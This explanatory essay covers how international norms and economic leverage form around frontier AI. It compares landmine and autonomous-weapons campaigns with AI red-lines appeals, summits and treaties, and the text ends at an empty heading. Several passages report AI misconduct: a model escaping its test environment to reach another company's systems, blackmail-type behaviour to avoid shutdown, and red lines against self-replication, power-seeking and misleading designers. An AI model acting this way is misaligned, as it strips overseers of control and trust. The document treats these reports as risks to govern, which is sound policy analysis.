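# How international norms on frontier AI are formed and when economic leverage should follow

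## What are international norms and economic leverage?

An international norm is a standard of behaviour that states, and sometimes companies, widely regard as binding on them, whether or not it is law. Economic leverage is the ability to change another actor's policy by granting, withholding or threatening to withhold trade, technology, finance or market access. Governments sometimes combine the two, for instance by refusing to trade with a country that breaks a norm. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. Governments, companies and campaigners are now trying to establish norms for frontier AI, and some want trade measures to back those norms.

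### Norms and habits

Political scientists define a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, call this quality of appropriateness "oughtness" and use it to separate norms from other kinds of rules. A state that breaks a norm meets disapproval, while one that follows it may earn praise or, if everybody takes the norm for granted, no reaction. A norm need not be good. Slaveholders, and many people who held no slaves, once thought slavery was proper, and the institution depended on that belief.

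Nobody can observe a sense of "ought" directly, so researchers look at what governments say when they depart from the standard. Finnemore and Sikkink give the example of American officials in the 1990s, who explained at some length why the United States had to keep using landmines in South Korea. The officials would not have needed to explain this if no norm against mines had been emerging.

The United States kept its landmines, though. Finnemore and Sikkink treat whether a norm exists and how states behave as separate questions, because otherwise nobody could ask whether norms change behaviour. They also say that a norm can be strong or weak, and that it can hold in only one region. So there is rarely a yes-or-no answer to whether a norm exists, and the answer depends a good deal on how many actors must share a judgement before it counts as a norm.

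A habit is a regular practice that a state can drop without having to justify itself. Lawyers draw a similar line when they look for customary international law, the unwritten rules that bind states because states follow them in the belief that the law requires it. The International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018) gives the example of the red carpet, which governments reliably roll out for visiting heads of state without thinking they have a legal duty to. In the *Asylum* case, the International Court of Justice declined to recognise a customary rule on asylum because states that respected asylum granted by other states on their territory seemed to have done so out of convenience or political expediency, not a feeling of legal obligation.

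A norm in the political scientists' sense needs less than this. It takes a shared judgement that some conduct is right or wrong, without any belief that the law demands it. (By that test the red carpet is a borderline case, since a host who left it out might well cause offence.)

### Soft law and treaties

Governments often write their norms down, and they can choose how firmly to commit to them. Soft law consists of written commitments that are not legally binding, such as declarations and codes of conduct. A treaty is a written agreement by which states intend to bind themselves under international law. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) points out that a non-binding declaration could have exactly the same content as a treaty. For example, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 was openly aspirational, and the later International Covenant on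 Civil and Political Rights turned much the same ideas into binding obligations, with more detail and some modest institutions.

Whether an international agreement is legally binding depends on whether the participants meant to be legally bound. The International Law Commission, the UN body that works on clarifying and codifying international law, is drafting guidance on non-binding agreements. *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements* (Fife, 2026) sets out this test and the rest of the position that the Commission's drafting committee had reached by June 2026. A title such as "memorandum of understanding" does not settle the question. A clause declaring the text non-binding is normally sufficient to show that the participants did not mean to be bound, but other provisions may contradict it.

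The committee's definition covers agreements among states and international organisations but excludes private entities. This is awkward for AI, where companies often sign alongside governments, as they did with the Paris Call, a declaration on frontier AI safety that France launched on 9 November 2026. Such a text is still soft law in the ordinary sense, but it falls outside the committee's definition.

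*Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) argues that states, firms and activists often prefer soft law, and don't just settle for it when they fail to get something better. Soft law suits cases where they still disagree about the norm or where governments closely guard their freedom of action. Both conditions hold for AI, and the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) accordingly predicted that non-binding agreements would come first and that treaties on many AI issues would be out of reach in the short and medium term.

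### The three scales of legalisation

Agreements can be described more precisely than as "soft" or "binding". Abbott, Keohane and their co-authors rate any agreement on three scales, each running from low to high.

*Obligation* is the degree to which the participants are legally bound. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a Cold War accord on security and cooperation in Europe, ranks low because its signatories ruled out registering it with the United Nations as a treaty. Many agreements are binding but have escape clauses, which weaken the obligation. Most arms control treaties, for example, let a party withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

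*Precision* is how clearly the rules specify the conduct they require. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is binding, but its sixth article only requires the parties to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament, and it is hard to say what would count as a breach. Vagueness is a bigger problem in international law than in domestic law. A national court can decide case by case what a phrase like "due care" requires. Most international rules have no such court, so the governments that a vague rule is meant to restrain usually interpret it themselves.

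*Delegation* is the authority that participants give a third party to interpret or apply the rules, settle disputes or make further rules. When Abbott and colleagues wrote, delegation was strong in the World Trade Organization (WTO), which had a dispute procedure and an appellate tribunal that ruled on what the trade agreements meant. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water was binding and quite precise, but it gave almost no authority to anyone outside the parties.

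Agreements can change on one scale without changing on the others. In 1985 governments adopted a convention on the ozone layer that was legally binding but mostly urged them to act. Two years later they added the Montreal Protocol, which was far more precise but still delegated little authority. Asking only whether an AI agreement is binding would miss a similar increase in precision. A non-binding text with exact testing requirements may constrain a developer more than a treaty with only a general duty to act responsibly.

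Abbott and colleagues define legalisation by the features of the rules, so rules can score high on all three scales without being obeyed. They treat compliance as a separate question, much as Finnemore and Sikkink do with norms, and do not claim that more legalisation is always better.

### Economic leverage and its forms

International law has no police force, so states that want a rule kept often have to enforce it themselves. One way to do this is through economic leverage, which takes several forms.

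- A sanction is a penalty, such as an import ban, a freeze on assets or a cut in aid, that a government imposes or threatens because of another government's conduct. A threat that works leaves no sanction behind to count.
- An export control is a legal restriction on selling or transferring specified goods, software or services abroad. For AI the obvious goods are advanced chips.
- Conditions on market access let foreign firms sell in a country only if they meet its standard. This is one kind of conditionality, which means making any benefit depend on meeting a stated standard. It can reach a company directly, even when the company's own government has agreed to nothing.
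- A positive inducement is a reward for cooperating, such as money, technology or membership of a club.

Pax Silica, a US-led partnership to secure supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths, shows how an inducement can work. Its founding declaration is non-binding, but *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes an accompanying US programme that offers awards of $1 million to $50 million for a system to speed up shipments of semiconductors, AI infrastructure and critical minerals. The pilot is in Panama, which had just joined, and the system would expand to other members if the pilot succeeds.

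Scholars disagree about whether rewards or penalties do more to make states keep their agreements. *Compliance with International Agreements* (Simmons, 1998) reviews the dispute. One camp favours negotiation and positive incentives. Its critics reply that these work only for commitments that are easy to keep, and that harder ones need some form of enforcement.

Whether a norm is legally binding affects which measures a government can justify. When a state breaches a binding obligation, international law allows the injured state to respond within limits, including proportionality. Under WTO rules, for example, it can withdraw equivalent trade concessions. Non-binding texts carry no legal remedies. Governments can criticise a state that ignores one and apply political pressure, but they cannot use the broken promise to legally justify a trade measure that would otherwise be unlawful.

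### Enforcing a standard or weakening a rival

Simmons separates compliance with agreed rules from giving in to another state's demands "based on the exercise of power alone". The same distinction applies to the state applying the pressure. Suppose one country stops selling advanced chips to another. The chips, the law and the customs forms could be the same whether it is using this leverage to enforce a standard or to weaken a rival. It is enforcing a standard if it will resume sales once the other country's AI developers accept outside safety testing, and weakening a rival if it means to keep that country's models a generation behind regardless of what the developers do.

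Two tests help tell them apart, which are whether the restriction ends when the target meets the standard and whether the country imposing it accepts the same standard for itself and its friends. The evidence will often be mixed, because a government can want both safety and an advantage. Simmons also notes that agreements between unequal states are rarely perfectly voluntary, so a state may comply partly from obligation and partly because it feels coerced.

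This distinction affects how the target responds. A government that expects to lose access to chips whatever it does has no reason to change its safety policy and a strong reason to build its own chips. A country that sincerely wants to enforce a standard therefore has to persuade the target that it would lift the restriction if the target complied.

### Domestic constituencies

Foreign pressure also has to work through domestic politics. A domestic constituency is a group within a country that gains or loses from an international rule and can reward or punish its government for it. Examples include exporters who depend on open foreign markets and manufacturers who want protection from imports. Such groups can influence a rule before anyone breaks it. According to a theoretical study cited by Simmons, enforcement of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the WTO's predecessor, was weak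 because most governments expected that interest groups at home might one day force them to violate the rules, and so preferred mild punishments.

Domestic constituencies can also move a government towards a norm. Finnemore and Sikkink describe campaigners who hold a minority view at home and use an international norm to strengthen their position in the domestic debate. In this way, a government may come to follow a rule that no foreign power could force on it, provided such campaigners exist and have some influence.

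### Why frontier AI raises the question

A small number of companies, nearly all of them American or Chinese, build the leading general-purpose models. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI supercomputers, public and private, was in the United States in 2025, 15% was in China and 10% was in the rest of the world. American institutions produced 59 of that year's 107 notable AI models and Chinese institutions produced 35, and 91% of notable models came from the private sector.

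The computing figures are rough estimates. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, report the same 75% and 15% for March 2025, from a dataset they think covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. They believe the overall distribution is still broadly representative. They also warn that a supercomputer's location does not show who uses it, since customers can rent many of these systems remotely. The United States would still be far ahead if the figures were off by several points either way.

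This concentration gives some governments a great deal of leverage, including some outside the two leading countries. The United Nations panel lists steps in the chip supply chain where a single company has 80% or more of the world market: ASML in Europe for the most advanced lithography machines, TSMC in East Asia for leading-edge chip production, and NVIDIA in the United States for chip design. Countries that rent or buy their computing power from abroad are vulnerable to having it withdrawn, a threat the panel describes as "coercive power".

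The risks of frontier AI are much less concentrated than its development. The panel warns that advanced models may help people with little expertise carry out cyberattacks or misuse biotechnology, and that developers lack reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. It judges poorer countries especially vulnerable to misuse because they are less able to absorb the damage. Borders offer limited protection because once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numerical parameters that make it work, anyone can download and run it, and the developer cannot take it back.

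The signatories of the Paris Call endorsed a text that, according to Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026), describes AI's risks as global and more than states or companies can manage alone. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that policymakers also committed to clarifying who is responsible for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses national borders.

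Most countries share the risks of frontier AI but do not build it, and the few governments able to restrict its inputs may be tempted to do so before countries agree on a standard. It is also unclear who inside the leading countries would object if a standard were broken. An exporter notices when a foreign market closes, but a skipped safety test may harm nobody that year. Must a norm be established before economic pressure can change a government's policy, and does the answer hold where few people at home will defend the norm?

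## How do campaigns turn a concern into an international norm?

An international norm usually starts with a few people who think some accepted practice is wrong and set out to change it. Political scientists call them norm entrepreneurs, a term that also covers organisations and states. Finnemore and Sikkink divide the process into three stages. The norm emerges, then spreads quickly from government to government (a "cascade"), and finally governments internalise it, meaning they follow it more or less automatically. Many norms never get past the first stage.

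### The norm life cycle

During emergence, norm entrepreneurs work mainly by persuasion. Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker, was at the battle of Solferino in 1859 and later helped found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). He and his colleagues wanted armies to treat medical staff and the wounded as neutral. Commanders were used to keeping captured doctors and supplies as spoils of war, so the ICRC had to convince them that protecting the wounded was compatible with their war aims. Finnemore and Sikkink think it is very hard to explain what motivates such people without mentioning empathy, altruism or belief in the idea itself.

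Norm entrepreneurs need an organisation to work from, and the organisation affects what they can promote. Many economists at the World Bank, for instance, resisted anti-poverty norms because nobody could quantify the costs and benefits. Campaigning groups can rarely force a powerful state to do anything, so they rely on information and on access to journalists and officials. Getting the norm into international rules early also helps, because written rules specify what counts as a violation and let supporters coordinate their response. After the Gulf War, existing rules on chemical and biological weapons helped governments organise near-universal sanctions on Iraq. Votes for women, however, began to spread without any international rules.

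A norm reaches its tipping point when enough states have adopted it that others start to follow. In past cases, this has rarely happened before about a third of all states had adopted the norm. Which states adopt it also matters. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without that state, though a state can also be critical because of its moral standing.

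Women's suffrage shows the pattern most clearly. It took more than eighty years, from the Seneca Falls Conference of 1848 until 1930, for twenty states to give women the vote, all under strong pressure from suffrage organisations at home. Some forty-eight more followed in the next twenty years, including some whose governments faced no such pressure.

The one-third figure comes from norms that had already spread. Finnemore and Sikkink admit that nobody has explained why norms tip or how to predict when one will. Counting a norm's supporters is therefore a poor way to forecast its success.

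Once a cascade is under way, governments adopt the norm for different reasons. Some want legitimacy, partly because citizens judge their own government by what other countries say about it. Others want to belong, or have leaders who want to be well thought of. States that already follow the norm use praise and criticism to encourage others to adopt it, and may add material rewards and sanctions. In Finnemore and Sikkink's account, economic pressure belongs mainly at this stage, where it helps bring reluctant states into line with a standard that many others have already accepted.

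A norm becomes internalised as professional training, new government offices and repetition make it routine, and eventually hardly anyone debates it. For example, few people now dispute that women should be able to vote or that armies must not shoot medics.

### Which concerns spread

Campaigners whose own government ignores them can seek help abroad. Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink call this the boomerang pattern in *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998). The campaigners pass information to allies in other countries, who get their own governments or international organisations to put pressure on the first government. Human rights groups in Argentina did this under the military government of the late 1970s, and the United States cut off military aid. The method depends on the target needing something from abroad or caring about its reputation there, so a powerful government that does neither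 is hard to pressure this way.

Keck and Sikkink also argue that campaigns do better across cultures when they are about bodily harm to vulnerable or innocent people, especially if a short causal chain links somebody's action to the injury. They say the same of campaigns for legal equality of opportunity. This could explain why the movements against slavery and for women's suffrage succeeded, while a powerful temperance movement, run by many of the same people, did not. Norms against smoking gained strength once people learned that second-hand smoke harmed bystanders.

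Framing can offset some of an issue's disadvantages. Opponents of female genital mutilation made little progress while people called the practice "female circumcision", because many cultures value male circumcision. They did much better after they renamed it and presented it as violence against women. Richard Price, who studied the taboo on chemical weapons, doubts that the issue itself matters so much. He points out that these weapons are no more terrible than others that remain legal, and thinks the taboo survived partly because people associated chemical weapons with poison, which was already forbidden.

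### Gatekeepers

A terrible weapon and a committed group of campaigners may not be enough to start a large campaign. Carpenter (2011), in *Vetting the Advocacy Agenda*, compared weapons that had attracted campaigns, such as landmines and blinding lasers, with depleted uranium and autonomous weapons, which at the time had not. She concluded that the best-connected organisations act as gatekeepers and largely decide which issues get attention. In disarmament, the main gatekeepers are the ICRC and Human Rights Watch. Smaller groups tend to join only once a gatekeeper commits.

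Autonomous weapons soon gave her a good test. World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy* recounts that a small group, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, had been warning about them since 2004 while other campaigners virtually ignored it. In 2012 Human Rights Watch published a report calling for a ban. Within a month nine well-known organisations had joined the steering committee of a new campaign, which launched in London in April 2013.

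*'Targeting Lethal Weapons'* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen, 2019) argues that Carpenter gives the big organisations too much credit. It traces membership and careers across six disarmament campaigns and finds a small set of professionals who kept moving between organisations and taking their expertise with them. On this view, a new campaign starts when experienced staff become free or when rivals compete to be first on an issue, whether or not political conditions are favourable. Some campaigns therefore start without the money or government support they need. Both accounts imply that the seriousness of a danger is a poor guide to whether anyone will campaign against it.

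### States and firms that resist

Every new norm has to compete with existing norms and interests, and some people work to defend these. Alan Bloomfield, in *Norm antipreneurs and theorising resistance to normative change* (2016), calls them antipreneurs and argues that they usually have the easier job. Supporters of a new rule must show that it is needed and get it through every stage of a negotiation, while antipreneurs only have to block it at one. Carpenter recounts on the political science blog Duck of Minerva that the campaigners against autonomous weapons met this kind of resistance before they had won over the disarmament organisations.

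Firms resist too, often through governments. In 2000 an expert committee reported to the World Health Organization that tobacco companies had tried to undermine the organization's work, in part by trying to persuade developing countries that tobacco control was a rich-world agenda pursued at their expense.

AI safety has met the same suspicion, without anyone having to invent it. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, who worked on the negotiations for the UN's Global Digital Compact, said on the podcast *Global Dispatches* that some developing countries, with nuclear non-proliferation in mind, had asked whether "safety" was a way to keep the technology from them. She sees more agreement on safety now but describes it as very recent.

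### The campaign against landmines

Six non-governmental organisations, including Human Rights Watch, founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. They first worked through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts especially cruel or indiscriminate weapons. Its members decide by consensus, and a conference in 1996 produced only modest new limits on mines. Canada then invited sympathetic governments to negotiate a total ban outside the CCW, under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote.

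By May 1997, about sixty states supported the landmine ban, close to a third of the world's states. France and Britain, which both produced mines, began supporting it in the middle of that year. South Africa's support under Nelson Mandela was particularly influential in Africa. More than 120 states signed the treaty in Ottawa in December. The United States, which had wanted an exception for Korea, did not sign, and neither did Russia or China. Finnemore and Sikkink take this as evidence that a norm cascade needs some critical states but not all of them.

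The ban also affected states that never joined. The United States used almost no antipersonnel mines after 1991. Russia, however, has laid them on a large scale in Ukraine. In 2025 the norm also weakened among countries that had accepted it. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the treaty. All five border Russia, and they said that the military threat had grown. Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty, although the treaty has no provision for suspension.

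These withdrawals suggest that the five governments had not internalised the norm. The Baltic states joined between 2003 and 2005, around the time they entered the European Union and NATO, and Finland and Poland joined only in 2012. They may have signed mostly to fit in with their allies, as Finnemore and Sikkink would expect of latecomers, which would make it less surprising that they left when the disadvantages of staying grew. About 160 states remained in the treaty. The departing governments also explained their decisions and promised to go on protecting civilians, so they evidently still felt some need to justify using mines. However, the treaty requires withdrawing states to give reasons, so the explanations alone prove little. The norm lasted for more than 25 years in countries that felt fairly safe, and it was weakest where a government expected to need the weapon.

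### The campaign against autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets using sensor data, without further human input. Governments have discussed them in the CCW since 2014. At the review conference in December 2021, Russia, the United States and others blocked any move towards binding rules, and the members sent the subject back to a committee of experts. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* quotes a representative of the Stop Killer Robots campaign calling the conference a dead end. The campaign suggested that willing states should agree among themselves and then press the others, as states had done with landmines.

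Five years later, the talks had not advanced. Before the conference of November 2026, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening such negotiations. Countries instead agreed to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments and that Russian procedural objections forced the cancellation of several formal meetings.

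The result was still a small step forward. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) explains that the experts can now develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. But the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and reminded governments that 163 states had called in a UN General Assembly committee the month before for negotiations.

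That is far more than a third of the world's states. A vote for negotiations commits a government to less than adopting a norm does, but if the number of states mattered most, autonomous weapons would be well ahead of where landmines stood in May 1997. Blinding lasers, which governments banned in 1995, are a useful comparison for both.

| Weapon | Value to the major military powers | Visible victims | How governments decided | Result |
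|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antipersonnel mines | Limited for most, though the United States wanted them in Korea | Very many civilians | By consensus until 1996, then outside the CCW with voting | Binding treaty in 1997 without the largest powers |
| Blinding lasers | Very little | Almost none, since the ban was pre-emptive | By consensus in the CCW | Binding protocol in 1995 |
| Autonomous weapons | High and rising | Few that the public can identify | By consensus in the CCW | Two more years of talks in 2026 |

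Governments banned blinding lasers even though the weapons had hardly any victims and the ban had to go through the same consensus forum. So neither obstacle is enough by itself to prevent a ban. The lasers differed from autonomous weapons mainly in that no major army wanted them much. Military value therefore looks like the most important of the three differences, although three cases are too few to be sure.

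Victims still matter, because the harm they suffer can outweigh some of a weapon's military value. Pictures of injured civilians helped persuade governments to give up mines their armies were already using. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen noted in 2019 that the campaign against autonomous weapons had no such victims and no simple message. It also lacked a government willing to lead as Canada had done on mines. Some people in humanitarian circles even thought these weapons might spare civilians by reducing human error.

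The CCW's consensus rule gives any member a veto, but governments can choose to negotiate somewhere else. World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning 'Killer Robots'* points out that campaigners against landmines and cluster munitions each left the CCW after a single failed attempt, while the robots campaign stayed for years, partly because of the COVID-19 pandemic. Leaving would probably have produced a treaty by now, but without the countries that build the most advanced weapons. Their absence matters more for autonomous weapons than it did for mines, because a country that gives up mines makes its own fields safer whatever the United States does, while giving up autonomous weapons doesn't protect it from those of its enemies.

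### The campaigns on frontier AI

Campaigners on frontier AI have mostly asked for "red lines", by which they mean things that no AI system may do or that nobody may use AI for. Scientists were among the first to draft a list. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together leading researchers from China and the West, and its signatories include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposed five lines. No AI system should

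- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help,
- unduly increase its own power and influence,
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction,
- carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious losses, or
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about its ability to do any of these things.

The scientists also asked governments to register the most powerful models, and asked developers and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. More unusually, they wanted countries to have access to global markets only if an international audit found that their regulations met the agreed standard. They proposed this economic leverage before any government had accepted the lines it was meant to enforce.

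Eighteen months later, on 22 September 2025, two non-governmental organisations, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. It urged governments to agree on red lines with "robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article supporting the campaign, puts the initial support at more than 200 prominent people and 50 organisations. Those numbers have since passed 300 and 90. The signatories include former presidents of Ireland and Colombia and a former head of the organisation that enforces the chemical weapons ban. Several signatories work for companies the red lines would restrict, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton. The Chinese AI company Z.ai signed as an organisation.

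In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a statement with a simpler demand, a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. Superintelligence here means AI that outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. (Since September 2026, US federal agencies have had to call AI in general "Super Intelligence", which is a different use of the term.) Well over 100,000 people signed, including Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon.

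The UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, Volker Türk, spoke only for his office when he addressed the Human Rights Council on 7 September 2026. *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he asked the countries that host AI development or belong to its supply chains to agree on red lines. As an example, he said that AI is "too powerful" if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails its developers to avoid being turned off. Stanciuc notes that something like both has already happened, so some existing systems are already too powerful by Türk's standard. OpenAI confirmed in July that one of its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, and several laboratories have reported blackmail-type behaviour in evaluations.

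None of these appeals has achieved its main demand. As of December 2026, governments have not agreed on any enforceable set of red lines, and neither the United States nor China has banned work on superintelligence. The organisers of the Global Call can point to six workshops in five countries and contact with diplomats from more than twenty. They report that the same six concerns came up at each workshop, including biological weapons, loss of control and the safety of children. Governments have begun to use similar language in their declarations. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, mentions a declaration that AI must stay under human control, which 22 countries adopted two weeks after Türk's speech. The campaigns may well have contributed to this change in language, but the Hugging Face incident is at least as good an explanation, and nobody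 has separated their effects.

In Finnemore and Sikkink's terms, a norm on frontier AI is still emerging, and the main difficulty is getting critical states to adopt it. Sixty governments could start a cascade on landmines because most of them had mines to give up, but most governments have no frontier AI to restrict. The United States and China are critical in the strict sense. In the same week as the 22-country declaration, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Both countries also expect military benefits from frontier AI, as they do from autonomous weapons.

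The risks do not suit a campaign very well either. Loss of control over an AI system has no victims yet for a campaigner to photograph, and the causal chain from a training run to an injury is long. If Keck and Sikkink are right, the lines that protect children should spread faster than those on self-improvement, even though many of the scientists worry more about self-improvement. A serious accident could change this quickly.

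The traditional gatekeepers also show no sign of having adopted the issue. The ICRC, Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International are not listed among the signatories of the Global Call. They are busy with autonomous weapons, and will be until 2028 because of the new talks. Their absence may matter less than it would in a campaign against a weapon, because famous scientists can get a hearing for concerns about frontier AI without their help.

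Frontier AI campaigners can go directly to companies, an option that was of little use against landmines. Finnemore and Sikkink mention environmental activists who put pressure on McDonald's over its foam packaging instead of waiting for a law. Türk intends to deal directly with AI companies in a similar way. Foreign governments could also put pressure on companies. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, wants every country to shut out those that cannot meet basic safety requirements. For American campaigners facing a reluctant government, this would be a version of the boomerang, aimed at firms that need foreign customers.

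### Does a call without a specific line commit anyone?

Critics of the Global Call object that it does not name any red lines. They say almost everybody favours good rules for AI, including the heads of AI companies, so a call for unspecified prohibitions commits its signatories to nothing. The signatories may believe they have endorsed quite different things and disagree when somebody has to write the text. The critics also object to the examples on the campaign's website. One would prohibit AI systems that "facilitate the development of weapons of mass destruction", but it is unclear how much help counts, and some existing models arguably cross that line already.

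The organisers left the lines out deliberately, saying that scientists and diplomats should define them together. One organiser said a specific line would probably have made the project fail, because even the core team could not agree on the wording and thought some versions would do harm. The organisers also say the call still has substance because it asks for enforced international prohibitions by a deadline. A threshold can be useful even if it is somewhat arbitrary, as is the fixed, very small probability of disaster that regulators allow for nuclear plants and aircraft.

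This defence is reasonable for a first step, because early campaigns need signatories and a vague text can attract people who would never agree on a precise one. But the analogy with nuclear plants weakens the organisers' case, since nuclear regulators did choose a number. A government can endorse "red lines for AI" today without changing anything it does, but it could not claim to support the landmine campaign while still laying mines, because that campaign demanded a complete ban on one kind of weapon from the beginning.

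The campaign's own supporters accept that its demands have to become more specific. *AI governance through global red lines* argues that a red line is only useful if someone can test whether a system will cross it. Unauthorised self-replication is a fairly good candidate because it involves identifiable actions. "Power-seeking" is much harder to test for, since a system that asks for more computing power to finish its task might or might not qualify. The article also argues that the developers of many current systems probably could not prove that their models will respect such a line, and that they should redesign the systems if they cannot. A company that accepts a general appeal may well fight such a requirement, so campaigns should expect more opposition as their demands become more specific.

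In 2024, the American and Chinese leaders agreed on one specific limit, that humans and not AI should decide on the use of nuclear weapons. As with the ban on blinding lasers, they probably gave up little by agreeing, because neither government appears to have wanted to hand that decision to a machine.

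## What have states and companies agreed about frontier AI?

The nuclear understanding of 2024 is one of about a dozen agreements that bear on frontier AI. All but two are soft law. The exceptions are a European human rights convention and the founding agreement of a Chinese-led organisation, and neither limits the models a company may build. New texts have been coming faster, with governments, companies and the United Nations issuing five in the nine weeks from 21 September to 23 November 2026.

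### The AI summits, 2023 to early 2026

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They agreed that companies building unusually powerful and potentially harmful systems have "a particularly strong responsibility" for their safety, which includes testing them. They also encouraged developers to be open about how they measure and reduce risks. These commitments are so general that they would be hard to break, and the declaration's main value is that the United States and China, the two leading AI countries, both signed it.

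At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made a more specific promise. TVC News names OpenAI, Google and Meta among them, along with firms from China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Each company promised to publish the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. As written, this is still the strictest commitment in any of these texts, but each company sets its own threshold and decides for itself whether a model has reached it. Governments and companies planned to define common thresholds at the next summit, in Paris.

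France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit, and CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* treats the name as a sign that the hosts had shifted their focus from safety to the adoption of AI. Sixty countries signed the final statement, according to Global Relay's *From AI safety to AI action*, but the United States and Britain refused. If the statement resembled the leaked draft, their refusal did little harm to safety, because RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* calls that draft vague and finds no firm commitments in it. India's AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, continued in the same direction. It concentrated on access to AI and its uses in developing countries, and ended with another voluntary declaration.

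### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the European Union. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the European Union all signed on the first day. The convention binds only signatories that ratify it. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and had received no ratifications a year after it opened.

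Even if it were in force, the treaty would do little about frontier AI. It requires governments to ensure that AI use respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to assess and reduce risks to these. It does not cover national defence, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect national security. It also mostly exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, including the training of new models. Governments can either apply its rules directly to private companies or deal with them through "other appropriate measures". China took no part in the negotiations.

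By the criteria of Abbott et al., the convention would rank high on obligation and low on precision. It would also rank low on delegation because the parties would report to one another and no court would hear complaints.

### The UN dialogue and China's new organisation

A 2025 UN General Assembly resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments meet, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members assess the evidence. The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Tanner and colleagues describe it as the first international forum on AI to bring all 193 member states together with companies, researchers and civil society. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), UN Secretary-General António Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never joined a discussion on AI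 before.

The Dialogue was a forum for discussion and produced no commitments. During the preparations, more than 1,500 written submissions came in over six months. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth.

The panel presented its first report at the same session. The panel can help governments agree on what the risks are, but its co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise its work. In September it added a brief on the risks of losing human control, which Guterres welcomed, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). The panel has a three-year mandate, but the General Assembly has so far authorised only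 one more session of the Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in 2025, and 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it in Shanghai in July 2026. An agreement that founds an intergovernmental organisation is normally a treaty, so this may well be the most binding text of the year, but it binds members only to running an organisation together. Chinese officials present WAICO as a platform for cooperation on innovation. It could later start testing or restricting models, since standing organisations often take on new work. In June, the United States got 34 other countries to join it in signing a pro-growth statement on AI at the Pax Silica summit.

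### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

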